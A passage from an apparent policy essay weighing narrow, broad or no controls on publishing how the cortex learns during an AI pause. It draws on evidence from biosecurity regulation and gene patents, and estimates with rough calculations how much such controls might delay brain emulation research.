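| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold | 1 |

Even the last column probably overstates the effect of the rules. Funding for anthrax and Ebola research grew sharply at the same time, and extra funding rarely produces papers at the old rate. Some of the money paid for animal experiments in high-security laboratories, which are expensive under any rules. Morse, who helped design an earlier version of the rules, thinks the rules cannot explain the whole increase.

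The total number of papers and the number of institutions doing the research both rose. New scientists entered the field, though many did not stay. Foreign collaboration declined on anthrax but not on Ebola. In a later survey, 93 per cent of the investigators who responded agreed that the government should regulate these pathogens. So the rules made research slower and more expensive without severely damaging it, at least while government funding was generous.

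The complaints were mostly about administration. Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that some scientists had to record the exact volume of a sample each time they moved it between containers in the same laboratory. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, needed about a month to get into a top-security laboratory in 1998, but newcomers later waited six to nine months to enter even a less secure one for training. Restricting a learning rule would require background checks and access logs, though not freezers or protective suits. A nine-month wait would take up a quarter of a young researcher's three-year contract.

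### The case for open emulation

Secrecy could make emulation less safe as well as hinder research. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that openness might be safer, depending largely on whether people can secure the computers that run emulations. They think openness would make the technology safer if people can. If attackers can easily steal computing power, emulation is more likely to destabilise world politics, and openness may add to the danger. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively expect that computers can be made secure enough, so they favour open scientific methods and open-source software.

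They also think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because computers would be slower and its effects more gradual. On this view, a control that delayed emulation would make it less safe. The argument is weaker during a pause, since limits on chips might also slow the growth of computing power.

Eckersley and Sandberg's argument concerns what people might do with emulations. The main objection is that, although a secure computer can prevent somebody from stealing or copying an emulation, it cannot prevent an AI developer from reading an open paper on the cortex's learning rule and using the rule on other computers. Openness could therefore make emulation safer and still help developers get round the pause. The unpublished attacks on encryption that AI companies disclosed in 2026 also give reason to be less confident about computer security than in 2014.

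Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, though less firmly, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. The narrow control fits this suggestion fairly well, since sharing scans while withholding learning rules would push research in that order. But it would also leave the software that makes an emulation learn partly closed, and they would like outsiders to inspect that software.

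### Costs outside emulation

Doctors also want to know how the cortex learns, because recovery from a stroke involves relearning, and addiction and some kinds of memory loss involve learning that has gone wrong. In the invented case of the stroke laboratory, a drug company might want to target the very signal that the review panel kept secret. The company could apply for access, but it would struggle to run a clinical trial without telling doctors, patients and regulators what the drug did.

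Mistakes would also go unnoticed for longer. Suppose a learning rule contains a subtle error, and each laboratory that tries to use it has a 10 per cent chance of noticing. With thirty independent laboratories, the chance that at least one finds the error is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. With three approved laboratories, it is about 27 per cent. The government might keep a faulty rule secret, and emulation researchers might build on it.

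Zanichelli and colleagues already worry about recruitment. They say the field is so small that one person joining or leaving can change its direction, and they hope their work will attract newcomers. Secret work is harder to put on a CV. Students also have an obvious reason to prefer a subject where the government will not withhold their best result.

A broad control would affect many more researchers than a narrow one. Assume again that neuroscientists publish 20,000 relevant papers a year, of which ten are sensitive. If a broad control reduced follow-up work on all of them by 25 per cent, roughly as Celera's terms did for its genes, the loss would equal all the follow-up work on 5,000 typical papers. A narrow control that prevented all follow-up work on the ten sensitive papers would do as much damage only if each would otherwise have led to 500 times as much work as a typical paper. A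 real solution to credit assignment might lead to that much work, but most of the ten papers would not.

### Narrow, broad or no control

A rough calculation shows how much each control might delay emulation. A hypothetical twenty-year programme spends five years on worms, flies and fish, then ten on mapping and modelling mammalian brains without learning, and the last five on learning. A broad control on the cortex would slow the last fifteen years, while a narrow one would slow only the last five. The slowdowns below come from the studies of genes and pathogens, and assume that the budget stays the same and that papers are a fair measure of progress.

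| Assumed slowdown | Delay under the narrow control | Delay under the broad control |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent less work each year (Celera's genes) | 1.7 years | 5 years |
| 1.5 times the cost (Ebola) | 2.6 years | 8 years |
| 3.7 times the cost (anthrax) | 14 years | 41 years |

The bottom row is almost certainly too pessimistic, since security rules were only part of why anthrax research became so expensive. But no field in these studies had to work without its central discovery, so a narrow control that gave emulation researchers no access could cause a longer delay than any row suggests. With good access, the delay might be shorter than in the top row. Researchers could also start working on how the brain learns before they finished mapping it, so a slower final stage would matter less.

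A delay of two or three years matters when the secret may last only one to seven years. The narrow control could hold emulation back for about as long as it held back AI, but only if somebody made a discovery worth withholding. In a decade without such a discovery, emulation researchers would lose little more than the time they spent answering screening questions.

The one real advantage of the broad control is that it would catch discoveries about architecture and training signals that the narrow definition misses. It would also slow the research that produces dangerous discoveries, but if it slowed emulation by the same proportion, neuroscientists would make just as many of those discoveries before the first emulation was ready. The pause would have to hold for longer, and laboratories outside the coalition could carry on at full speed during that time.

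With no controls, emulation researchers at universities and AI developers would both get every published result immediately, but companies would still keep their own secrets. If Flourish found the cortex's learning rule and used it privately, emulation researchers might not learn of it for years. A narrow control that required companies to report such findings and gave emulation laboratories access to them could leave those laboratories better informed than having no controls would. Flourish's investors would probably demand compensation for losing an advantage they had paid for, and the company might move its laboratory to a country with no reporting requirement.
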